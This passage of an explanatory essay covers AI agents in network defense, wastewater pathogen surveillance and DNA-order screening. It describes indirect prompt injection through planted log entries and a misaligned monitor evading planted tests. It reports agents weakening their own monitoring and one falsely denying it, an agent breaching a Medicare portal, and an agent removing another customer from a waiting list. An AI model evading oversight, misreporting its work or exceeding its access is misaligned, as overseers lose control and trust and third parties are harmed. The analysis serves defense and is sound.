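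Practitioners mostly welcomed the plan but had more ordinary doubts. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio said that old equipment and slow patching would keep many essential organizations from defending themselves at machine speed. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked what would happen to a large scanner's findings and whether anyone would act on them. Project Glasswing ran into the same bottleneck. Michael Jepson, who leads penetration testing at CybaVerse, said that many organizations are breached because of weak passwords, poor monitoring and badly configured systems, and that an AI agent would not flag many of these problems as technical flaws. If Jepson is right, even agents that work perfectly could leave many of the usual ways into a network open.

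### Why defenders can't use AI as attackers do

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's own chief technology officer for architecture, raised some of the strongest doubts in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). He began with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

Martin reports the argument that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malware contacts its owner, and it can keep trying until that happens. Defensive work often has no such signal. A network may be quiet because the agent has stopped every intruder or because it has missed one. Many of the PatchBench fixes stopped a crash without removing the flaw, so even in patching, a seemingly clear test can be unreliable.

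Chismon also argued that a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender's mistake can damage the systems being protected. A bad patch could take down remote access for staff, and a bad firewall rule could stop part of the business. He wrote that some company directors would see a defensive mistake that stopped the business as much like an attack, except that they would have someone to blame. He concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

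This is a strong argument against handing over everything, but some actions are safer than others, as Chismon accepts. The post suggests starting with low-risk work, such as summarizing reports of new threats for analysts, and judging each possible action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating the billing clerk's laptop does well on nearly all of these criteria. Resetting every password in the hospital does badly, even if the agent is equally confident in both cases, because it would lock out thousands of people at once, some of whom might be treating patients.

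The comparison also depends on what happens if the defender does nothing. If ransomware is already spreading and the hospital will lose its network within the hour, even a clumsy shutdown may be better than waiting. But the agent has to predict that the attack will be that bad, and it could be wrong.

Chismon warned that defenders cannot yet depend on AI agents, and that making them dependable will require more research. He advised organizations to keep improving their security "the traditional way" in the meantime. His post is consistent with the Cyber Shield plan, which also calls for research, but it shows that the plan's central component does not yet exist in a form the agency would trust.

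### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

In May 2026, cyber agencies from all five countries published joint guidance on AI agents, the same document in which they advise organizations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. Their main technical advice is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security patches on a company's devices and has broad permission to change files. An insider who has no authority over the firewall's logs asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up those logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

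The agent in this example is what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that does something for a person who lacks them. It is not disloyal and has made no technical error. A hospital could prevent this by giving the agent permission to install approved patches and nothing else. It could also keep the logs on a separate system that the agent cannot change, which the agencies recommend as well. A detection agent especially should not be able to edit logs, since investigators will need them to find out what it did.

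Several of their other recommendations deal with privileges that grow or go stale:

- Check an agent's authorization every time it makes a request, not just when it starts.
- Issue temporary credentials for high-impact actions, so that a stolen key soon stops working.
- Do not let an agent change its own privileges.
- Have the system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and never leave that decision to the agent.

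A small program can enforce most of these rules whatever the agent's aims are. For some goals, the program would replace the agent in the trusted base, as the go-between did in the office with the firewall. It could guarantee that the agent never touches the prescription server, but not that the agent notices an intruder.

The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk work seems to rule out using them to guard a hospital. In July, however, the ASD said that agentic AI could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). The ASD advised defenders to begin with lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy as their confidence grows. A good record of handling everyday alerts would justify more confidence in the agent's reliability, but not in its loyalty or its resistance to a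 skilled attacker.

The agencies also want agents to stop and call a person when they are uncertain. That is sensible for most office work, but an attacker could keep an agent waiting by confusing it. A hospital would have to decide beforehand whether an agent that is uncertain overnight should wait for a person or act on its best guess.

### Attackers write part of the log

A detection agent faces the same danger as the AI in the office with the firewall, because a stranger can plant an instruction in the logs through a failed login, a file name or the subject line of an email. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants text where the agent will read it instead of addressing the agent directly.

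One survey rates agents by how freely they can read outside data, see sensitive information and take actions, among other things, and finds that more freedom generally means less security. A detection and response agent has a lot of freedom in all three areas. It has to read whatever strangers send, can see much of what happens on the network, and may be able to lock people out. A company can stop its travel-booking agent from reading unknown websites, but a detection agent can't do its job without reading data from strangers.

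False data can mislead a detection agent, just as a false bug report can mislead a patching agent. For example, an intruder could make an administrator's account look stolen, so that the agent locks out the person best able to stop the intrusion. The agent could make this mistake even if it reasoned correctly from the evidence it had. An agent with lasting memory could also store a false conclusion, such as that a certain address is harmless, and use it in later investigations.

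Researchers have measured how often prompt injection succeeds in general, but the results transfer poorly to network defense. In AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of tasks such as handling email and bank payments, Debenedetti and colleagues found that their attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the data. Those models are now old, and they were not tested on defending a network. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also caution that small changes in wording can alter the results of agent security tests, and that these tests only partly reflect real conditions.

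Even a low success rate may not be reassuring, because an attacker can make many failed logins with little effort. If each planted message has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, 200 messages have about an 87% chance of working at least once. The attacker does risk detection, because 200 strange usernames are suspicious and a simple program that counts failed logins could raise an alarm without interpreting any of them.

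The hospital can limit the damage by dividing the work. One agent reads the raw logs but cannot take action. It fills in a short form with the machine's name, the type of attack and the relevant log entries, and a separate program checks the form and permits only a few responses. The Five Eyes guidance also recommends separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. An injected instruction could still corrupt the form, so the hospital might isolate the wrong laptop or miss the right one. But it could no longer open the firewall or delete the records, because the program permits neither action.

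### OpenAI's agents and their monitors

All of this assumes the agent will respect the controls around it. In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents weakened safety monitoring inside the company. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not weakened them.

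OpenAI said its agents' weakening of its internal monitoring system might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too stubbornly, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. It is making monitoring harder to disable and developing tests for whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the agents were doing internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rank these incidents among its most severe.

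These two cases show that an agent can notice a safeguard, think about it and still make the wrong decision. They do not show how often this happens or that the agents had a hidden aim, and the agents were writing software, not defending a network. Such mistakes matter for defense because security teams routinely tell their tools to change the systems they monitor. The Five Eyes agencies give the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. The false denial is also a reason not to rely on an agent's account of what it did. A security team needs records that the agent cannot alter and someone to read them.

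In August, ASD (2026) described a milder, everyday example in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they wanted. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not reverse it.

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September and said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

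*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised, and that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how long the company took to disclose the breach. The government also had delays, which *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) traces through officials' emails and text messages.

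The breach shows that an agent can cross a security boundary during a task unrelated to hacking, which is a reason to limit what a defensive agent can reach even when its instructions sound harmless. It is not evidence that defensive agents fail, because this agent was not defending anything. The breach also changes what defenders have to look for, since an intruder may now be an agent that a company sent to do research and has lost track of. Disconnecting it is probably still the right response, though finding out whom to contact may take longer. The hospital's agent should not be the one to decide that the intruder is not malicious.

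## AI that watches for new pathogens

An AI that watches for disease usually needs only read access, because people decide whether to close a school or test a neighborhood. It could still contribute to a disaster by failing to report an outbreak. If a national disease monitor dismisses a new virus, the virus could spread for weeks before doctors notice and harm many more people than an intrusion missed by one hospital's security agent. The monitor may also read data about people's health and movements, so it could harm them even if it never misses an outbreak.

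### From the sewer to an alarm

Most disease monitoring looks for germs that scientists already know. A PCR test, for example, detects one chosen stretch of genetic material. *Metagenomics*, by the American biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, compares this to searching a document for a word. SecureBio also uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can in principle detect a virus that nobody has seen before.

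The process starts with sewage, an air sample or nasal swabs. At a sewage plant, a pump may collect a little wastewater at regular intervals for 24 hours. A laboratory extracts the genetic material, and a sequencing machine turns it into short strings of letters called reads. Software then compares the reads with known genomes and sorts them by the organism they probably came from. Most reads come from bacteria, including many that live in the sewer. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, puts the share of reads from human viruses at roughly 1 in 10,000.

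Next, software flags reads for a closer look, such as those that match a dangerous virus that shouldn't be there, match a known virus only in part, or belong to something that becomes more common every week. Finally, scientists try to confirm the finding. *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends taking another sample and using a different kind of test.

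Sequencing can detect a virus only if enough people are infected. To estimate how many, researchers calculate what share of the reads would come from the virus if 1% of the population had it, as SecureBio Detection's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* explains. If that share is one read in 10 million, it falls to about one in 100 million when only 0.1% of the population is infected. The laboratory would then need about 300 million reads for a 95% chance of seeing the virus even once, and a single read is weak evidence.

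McLaren estimates that detecting the COVID-19 virus in city wastewater when one person in 1,000 is infected takes roughly $1,000 of sequencing per sample. At that price, a country that tested 1,000 sites every day would spend $365 million a year on sequencing alone. Detecting the virus when one person in 10,000 was infected would cost about ten times as much. PCR is cheaper for any one virus, but the same sequencing covers every virus in the sample.

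Sampling airplane wastewater could cut the cost to about $75 per sample. In samples from Boston's airport, the share of human viruses was typically about 13 times larger than at a nearby treatment plant, probably because the waste had not passed through miles of sewer. However, the comparison used only four days of samples from one airport. An airport sample also contains waste from far fewer people than a treatment plant sample, so it may be more likely to miss a rare infection.

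### Where current programs use AI

SecureBio and its partners run CASPER, a wastewater sequencing network in the United States. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. SecureBio's software flags only a small fraction of the reads, but as the network grew, the flagged reads threatened to overwhelm the scientists who reviewed them. SecureBio now gives these reads to leading AI models, along with written criteria and access to a tool that searches public databases for similar sequences (SecureBio Detection, 2026). The models handle the clear-cut cases, which has reduced the scientists' workload by about 80%. But if a model wrongly dismisses a flagged read as harmless, a scientist may never see it.

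CASPER once detected a single case of measles in an area of more than a million people, and it has detected measles 21 times since. SecureBio cautions that it can't say how sensitive the method is without knowing how many cases the network missed. CASPER's fastest result took seven days from sample to notification, and SecureBio thinks it could cut this to five days, or to three with heavy investment. An outbreak in which infections double every three days grows about fivefold in seven days.

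England's wastewater monitoring network covers about 25 million people. *Sewage detectives* (UK Health Security Agency, 2026) describes untargeted sequencing that runs alongside targeted tests for viruses such as flu and norovirus. The targeted tests show only whether a virus is present. The program has received £3 million for its next phase, when it will also explore air sampling.

British hospitals have a separate sequencing program for patients with severe respiratory illness. It had 18 sites by July 2026 and took an average of seven hours to diagnose patients, compared with two to three days for standard tests, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). AI has a supporting role in British disease monitoring. UKHSA has AI tools that examine drug resistance in tuberculosis and predict which bird flu strains might infect people, and the government wants to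 use leading AI models more.

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses AI to look for outbreaks in the news and other public sources. Its system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), scans thousands of sources every day, and more than 125 member states use it, according to allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026). EIOS (2025) describes a new version of the system with built-in AI, which WHO developed with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the vendor Adappt.ai. In Ghana, staff from health, veterinary and environmental agencies use EIOS to scan the media and then verify what they find.

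That verification matters because anyone can publish a false report of an outbreak, or a web page with instructions meant for the AI. Strangers have fewer opportunities to manipulate an AI through sewage data. The Joint Research Centre also found in exploratory research that AI can pull together scattered outbreak information faster than people can, but its *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) calls for human oversight before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. There will be pressure to skip that oversight, because WHO (2026) wants every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand new threats within 24 hours of their appearance.

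### What data the systems want

A genome can show which virus is present, but officials also want to know who is sick, how badly, and where they caught it. Other kinds of data can help:

| Data | What it adds | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Human genetic traces | A rough measure of how much human waste a sample contains | Someone's identity, relatives or inherited diseases, if the sample comes from few people |
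| Clinical records | Whether a new virus makes people ill, and how severely | Diagnoses and treatments |
| Travel records | Where an infection came from and where it may go next | Trips and traveling companions |
| Location data | Which homes, schools or workplaces an outbreak has reached | Daily routines and relationships |

Officials do not always need the personal data. In November 2025, CASPER detected mumps downstream from an international airport. The genome exactly matched a vaccine strain that the United States does not use, so the likely source was someone vaccinated abroad shortly before flying in. SecureBio inferred this without a passenger list.

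Wastewater from a million people also reveals very little about any one of them. A sample from a single hospital or airplane is more privacy-sensitive, and UKHSA plans to try sampling at hospitals and transport hubs. McLaren's airplane samples had larger shares of both viral and human genetic material, so the cheapest samples for finding a virus may also pose more privacy risk. Programs can reduce this risk by deleting reads that match the human genome before sharing the data.

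Protecting people's privacy is a different problem from making sure the AI reports an outbreak. An accurate and loyal AI could still expose medical records if its supplier kept copies, and a government could use a well-functioning system to track its critics. An AI that is given only viral genomes cannot reveal anyone's diagnosis, but it could still miss or hide the start of a pandemic. Solving one problem can also make the other worse. If a health agency gives its raw data to a second team, that team may catch what the AI missed, but the data could then leak from either place.

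### One false alarm a day

A national system that tests 1,000 sites every day with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about one false alarm a day. If a dangerous new pathogen appeared once every ten years, staff would investigate about 3,650 false alarms for each real one. They might start to ignore the alarms, or let an AI clear them.

A second laboratory test can remove most of these alarms. If it wrongly confirms only 1% of them, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first test, three or four false alarms a year will remain. But for a new virus, the laboratory would first have to develop a suitable test.

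In *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*, Matus and Harrison (2026) describe how their company, Biobot Analytics, monitored wastewater at 14 sites covering about 14 million people during the 2026 World Cup. It sequenced 579 samples, using a method designed to capture more than 3,000 viruses, and found rubella at one site. The amount stayed flat instead of rising or falling as expected in an outbreak, and the genome matched a strain derived from a vaccine or a laboratory tool. The company then learned that a facility in the area made rubella antibodies and viral proteins. The facility was probably the source, but there was no validated wastewater PCR test for rubella to help confirm this.

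Repeating the sequencing would not have resolved this alarm, because the virus's genetic material was in the sewage. The company had to find out where the material came from. An AI with a list of local laboratories might have found the source sooner, but it might also have learned to dismiss any unusual virus found near a laboratory, including one that had escaped from it.

A contaminated batch of laboratory chemicals could also cause false alarms for the same virus at hundreds of sites on one day, which would look like a fast-moving national outbreak. Even without contamination, readings vary by chance. Nauta, McManus and colleagues (2023), in *Early detection of local SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks by wastewater surveillance*, simulated COVID-19 monitoring and found that the concentration of the virus in wastewater varied even when the number of infected people did not.

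Health officials have to decide what to do before all of this is settled. Biobot told its partners about worrying results in less than 12 hours on average, but the partners wanted to know how confident to be when the amount of virus was small, and how to explain the uncertainty to the public. Matus and Harrison now think the response needs more investment than sequencing does.

### How to check a silence

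When the system raises an alarm, a second laboratory can test the finding, but when there is no alarm, it has no finding to test. There may be no outbreak, but it is also possible that the infected people live outside the sampled area, that the laboratory lost the virus while preparing the sample, or that the AI failed to flag it. For a known disease such as measles, doctors' reports eventually reveal some of what the system missed. For a new disease, those reports may come only after the virus has spread widely.

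To measure how often the system misses a pathogen, someone has to plant known samples without revealing them to the laboratory or the AI. If the system catches 95 of 100 planted samples, the best estimate of its miss rate is 5%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Even a perfect score on 100 samples is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the system would have to catch about 300 samples in a row.

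Danish researchers have tried something similar with a real sewer. Kohle, Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens*, flushed a harmless strain of bacteria down a toilet on two days in 2019 and took samples at a treatment plant that served 36,000 people. They detected the strain both times. From the number of reads that matched it, they calculated that between 16 and 140 sick people would give a 95% chance of detection, or between one person in 2,250 and one in 257.

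The experiment was not blind. The researchers knew when to look and had added the strain's genome to their database, so they were not testing whether software could recognize something new. They also had to release far more bacteria than a small outbreak would. They estimated that each release matched the output of more than 80,000 sick people, so the detection limit depends on scaling the results down by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

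Growing about 180 liters of bacteria for every test would be impractical for a national program. SecureBio's team, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, experimented with genetic tracers instead, but its *NAO Updates January 2025* (2025) reports that untargeted sequencing would require prohibitively large quantities of them. Adding harmless genetic material to a sample once it reaches the laboratory is cheaper and tests everything except the sewer and the sampling. Inserting artificial reads into the data file is cheaper still. This tests only the software and the AI, but an agency could do it every day.

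A misaligned AI might learn to recognize these tests. If the planted reads always came from the same few viruses, or looked cleaner than real ones, the AI could report every planted sample and still hide a real outbreak. The agency should vary the reads, insert them at random times and keep the schedule secret from the AI. Even then, the AI could catch 299 of 300 planted pathogens and hide the one it was trying to spread, like the disloyal defender that left one software flaw unfixed.

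An honest AI could also do well on planted samples and fail on a truly new virus. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) found that AI models trained on biological data still struggle with cases very different from their training data. Planted samples should therefore include artificial genomes unlike anything in the database, although these still won't cover kinds of genomes that testers haven't thought of.

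The agency can also check some of what the AI dismisses. An outbreak that grows for weeks will usually produce many flagged reads, and to hide it, the AI would have to dismiss them all. If the agency sends a random 5% of dismissed flags to a scientist, and the outbreak has produced 100 of them, the chance that the scientist sees none is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But the scientist still has to recognize the virus, and the 100 flags may take too long to build up. The agency could also use a simple program that alerts a person whenever a sequence keeps becoming more common. The AI could not suppress that alert, so it would have less power to hide an outbreak.

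Keeping the raw data lets other people check later for pathogens that were missed. CASPER has published all 1.3 trillion of its sequencing reads, so outside groups can search them with different software. This means people don't have to rely entirely on SecureBio's AI when CASPER reports no new pathogen. But the reads can't reveal a virus that never reached the sequencing machine, and an outside group may not search them until people are already in the hospital.

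### Showing the AI less data

Publishing everything would be unacceptable for clinical records or phone locations. In *d/acc*, Buterin observes that people will often share such information only if they are confident it will be used for a single purpose. In the 2042 pandemic he imagines, thousands of people contribute air-tester readings through a system that hides their identities. Several techniques can limit what data an AI can access, but each has drawbacks and leaves something unprotected.

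In federated analysis, each institution runs the calculation on its own data and shares only the result. A health agency could send 200 hospitals a program that counts patients with unexplained pneumonia, and each hospital would return a single number. The agency's AI would never have access to patient records. The hospitals would have to record symptoms in the same way and maintain the software, which takes staff time. The AI also could not examine a strange case in detail, which is sometimes how doctors discover a new disease.

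A single number can still reveal a patient's identity. If a village has one patient with a rare illness, the neighbors may know who it is. An AI that can choose its own queries could also count all patients, then all patients except men aged 43, and subtract to get the number of men aged 43. The hospitals therefore need to limit which queries it can run. They also have to trust one another's answers, because the agency cannot easily tell if a hospital has miscounted.

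Pathogen genomes are easier to share than patient records. UKHSA collects anonymous pathogen data from NHS and other laboratories for national analysis, according to Edinburgh Infectious Diseases. An AI can use these genomes to spot a new strain without having the patients' names, though someone who knew where and when each sample was taken might still identify a patient.

Differential privacy protects against the subtraction trick by adding random noise to each answer. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether a particular person is in the data. For a simple count, a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, which here is 10 cases.

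That hardly matters if a city has 1,000 cases of flu. But the first sign of a new disease may be three unusual cases of pneumonia, and the noise would exceed three cases about 74% of the time. With ε = 1, the average noise falls to one case, but the factor rises to about 2.7. Repeated reports weaken the guarantee further. If one person's record affects 30 daily reports, each with ε = 0.1, the combined factor could reach e^3, or about 20. Differential privacy therefore works much better for tracking a known epidemic than for finding the first few cases of a new one. It also doesn't protect the original records from whoever adds the noise.

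A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In Buterin's scenario, the owner of an air tester could prove that a reading came from a genuine device without revealing which one. This would make it harder to flood the system with invented readings. Producing the proof can take thousands of times as much computing as the original calculation. That is manageable for one air reading but a heavy computing load for billions of genetic reads. The proof also cannot show that the tester was working properly or that its owner did not hold it next to a virus sample.

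These techniques reduce the harm that a leaky or disloyal AI could do to people's privacy, but they do not ensure that it will report an outbreak. They can even make a missed outbreak harder to detect, because an outside team has less data to recheck. A sensible compromise would be to give the AI totals for routine monitoring and let doctors examine individual records when something looks wrong. Doctors should also be able to start an investigation themselves, because otherwise the AI could prevent one by not reporting a problem.

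### Limits on data about dangerous pathogens

Some biological data could help an attacker even if they contain no patient information. UKHSA's bird flu tool can help officials decide which strains to watch, but a similar tool could help someone choose a more dangerous strain. One response is to keep the most hazardous data away from AI models. The Arc Institute did this with Evo 2, a genome model it released in 2025, by leaving viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data. But Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone with the skill and equipment can train it further on viral genomes from public databases.

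Governments could restrict the data itself. The British government has published guidance on safeguards for major holders of genomic data and will consider making it legally binding. It is also looking at legislation to reduce the risk of people misusing AI's biological capabilities. Yet its strategy also calls for government teams to share data by default and for Britain to build the world's most comprehensive pathogen data sets, because it needs them to monitor disease. It adds that these data sets should be secure and warns that attackers could corrupt the data used to train biological AI.

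These goals conflict less if the rules distinguish between kinds of data. An AI needs a known virus's genome to recognize it in sewage, but not the results of experiments on which mutations make the virus spread more easily. A government could leave most genomes public and keep such experimental results on secure computers, where approved researchers could use them. This would slow some legitimate vaccine research, and it would not remove the copies people already have. An attacker who obtained the data would still have to make the pathogen, which screening of DNA orders is meant to prevent.

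A tool that predicts how dangerous a new strain is may need the restricted results. It could run on the secure computers and return only a rating, with a limit on the number of requests so that nobody could use it to test thousands of variants. The AI that monitors the sewage would then never see the experimental data. Keeping the data from that AI matters most if it might be misaligned, because it could learn from the data even with read-only access.

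## AI that screens DNA orders and designs vaccines

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that build it to match a sequence the customer sends. Someone trying to make a pathogen could use the same service, so many companies screen orders before filling them. AI may soon help decide which orders they refuse. AI also designs proteins that could become vaccines and treatments, and making those proteins usually starts with a DNA order too.

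### How a company screens an order

When a university orders a gene from a company that makes DNA, the company's software compares the order with lists of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, because different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein. If the order closely resembles a listed sequence, an employee reviews it, and the company sometimes asks the customer for further assurances, according to *CRC-Screen* (2026).

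The company also checks that the university exists and that the stated purpose is plausible. Researchers have begun testing AI for these checks. The AI would have to read documents and websites that the customer may have written, so a dishonest customer could plant instructions in them.

Software can compare a DNA order with a list of known dangerous sequences without using AI, and when it flags an order, the reviewer can see which toxin the order resembles. But the software can miss a dangerous protein that resembles nothing on the list, and AI can now design proteins that differ considerably from natural ones and may still do the same job.

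### The Microsoft-led test

In October 2025, the journal *Science* published a Microsoft-led study of this weakness. The researchers used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin, and ran the designs through four screening programs. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that there were about 76,000 designs. The researchers worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

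The programs recognized nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. One program flagged only about 23% of the variants, and some versions of ricin escaped detection completely (Ticong, 2025, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*). After Microsoft warned the developers, most updated their programs, and average detection rose to 72%.

That average includes many variants that probably would not work as toxins. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives a final average of 97% for the variants that computer models judged more likely to work. Because this figure depends on the models' predictions, it excludes any variant that would have worked but that the models wrongly dismissed, even if every screening program missed it.

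A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to make proteins that both keep working and escape the updated screening programs. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) describe this result in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* and report their own test, in which they cut the redesigned sequences into short fragments.

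Two of the four updated programs still detected the fragments reliably. A third missed too many and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but different versions of both did better. The test somewhat favored the programs because it used only designs that at least three of the four had already caught at full length.

AI has also begun to design whole genomes. In September 2025, researchers published the first working AI-generated genomes for a virus, one that infects bacteria. *ADAPT*, a proposal for a research program on AI-enabled pathogens, notes that these genomes were similar enough to natural ones that existing screening could detect them.

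### Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does

Screening software could instead try to predict what a protein does, whatever it looks like. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that this will probably require the same kind of AI that could undermine the lists.

Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond sequence similarity*, suggest starting with small models that each look for one kind of harm. One model might check only whether a protein could disable a cell's protein-making machinery, as ricin does. It would classify the protein as probably capable of this, almost certainly incapable, or uncertain. A person would review the order unless the model confidently ruled out the harm. They think this is feasible because a protein has to meet strict physical and chemical requirements to work, and a model can learn these from examples. They would begin with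 toxins, which scientists understand relatively well, before attempting more complicated functions.

Using many such models could create a lot of work. Suppose a company screens 10,000 harmless sequences a day with ten models, each of which wrongly flags 1%. If their errors are independent, about 960 sequences a day will get at least one flag. The company could make the models less sensitive, but then they would miss more of the dangerous orders.

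It is also hard to know what a learned model will miss. Abel and colleagues acknowledge significant gaps in understanding where such models fail, especially on sequences unlike their training data, which are the ones a company would most want a prediction for. In July 2026, Wittmann and colleagues wrote that no screening system of this kind was ready for use, so for now most DNA screening does not depend on an AI's judgment.

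### Whom each screening system has to trust

The Common Mechanism is a free screening program from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss foundation. It compares an order with statistical profiles of dangerous sequences and then looks for the best matches among regulated pathogens, according to *commec*, the program's documentation. A company can run the program offline and keep its customers' orders private. The code and data are public, so anyone, including an attacker, can look for mistakes in them.

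The company does have to trust IBBIS to choose the right sequences and keep them current. IBBIS says the program catches more than 97% of AI-redesigned proteins, but also says it cannot guarantee that users will install updates. It has also been reluctant to include less obvious dangers in a program that anyone can read. Version 2.0 came out in July 2026, but IBBIS warned that without at least $206,000 in new funding, it would reduce the project to basic maintenance in November.

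SecureDNA, another free system, keeps both the orders and the list of hazards secret. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The DNA supplier's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces. It scrambles each piece with the help of several servers, which each hold a share of a secret key and don't see the pieces. A database then checks the scrambled pieces for exact matches in a scrambled list of hazards. If there are five shares and any three are enough to use the key, the system keeps working when two servers fail, and a thief has to break into three servers before the shares next change.

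Exact matching would normally miss a slightly altered toxin, so for some hazards SecureDNA's developers predict which variants would still work and add them to the list. The system does not use a model to screen individual orders. In a test on more than 67 million letters of DNA from companies in the United States, Europe and China, it denied 0.41% of genes, all closely related to a listed hazard.

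SecureDNA's users have to trust a list they cannot read. The system issues a signed receipt showing that it checked an order against a particular version of the list, but not that the list was complete. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, also point out that everyone relies on the SecureDNA Foundation, which generates the key, issues the main digital certificates and releases the software. Version 1.1.0 fixed a weakness they found in how parts of the system identified one another. Earlier mathematical proofs had covered the abstract cryptography, but not how the software used it.

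A company that used a learned model would have to trust the people who trained it, their data and the model's classification of unfamiliar sequences. Abel and colleagues want to restrict access to the most sensitive models and their training data. Trusted companies would receive a copy of the model, and others would send their orders to a screening service. This would make it harder for attackers to study the model, but fewer outsiders could look for threats it misses.

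A backdoored model could clear one dangerous sequence and classify every other order correctly. Someone could also leave that sequence off SecureDNA's list, but an auditor with access to the list could search for the sequence and find it missing. A learned model has no equivalent list of its outputs for every possible sequence that an auditor could check.

### New rules for DNA companies

In the United States, companies will also have to rely on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A White House policy issued on November 5, 2026 requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy DNA only from companies that use a NIST-verified screener. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that NIST will maintain the list and algorithm that determine which sequences are dangerous, and test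 screeners with simulated attacks. If every verified screener relies on the same list, they will all miss any dangerous sequence it omits.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but does not cover privately funded buyers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects that US rules could push foreign companies to screen orders if they want to sell to American customers.

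In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of companies screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, an attacker who chose a company at random would fail 72% of the time. An attacker who knew which companies did not screen could choose one of them, so another goal is to keep that information hard to find.

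### From a design to an approved vaccine

Research groups have already designed proteins that bind to influenza and the COVID-19 virus, according to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*. An AI that designs a vaccine or antibody has authority only to propose it, because people have to make and test the product before anyone else receives it.

Suppose a new coronavirus appears and an AI proposes 1,000 proteins that might train the immune system to recognize it. A laboratory orders DNA for the 50 most promising, grows the proteins in cells and discards those that don't fold properly. It gives the rest to mice and measures their antibodies, then exposes vaccinated animals to the virus. Researchers also test for toxicity. The best candidate then goes to a few dozen volunteers in a phase 1 trial, hundreds in phase 2 and thousands or tens of thousands in phase 3. Regulators review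 the results and inspect the manufacturing, and doctors report side effects after approval.

An antibody goes through similar stages, but it acts on the body directly instead of training the immune system. In late 2025 the American company Generate:Biomedicines announced phase 3 trials of an antibody it had engineered with AI to treat severe asthma. It planned to enroll about 1,600 patients and treat them for a year.

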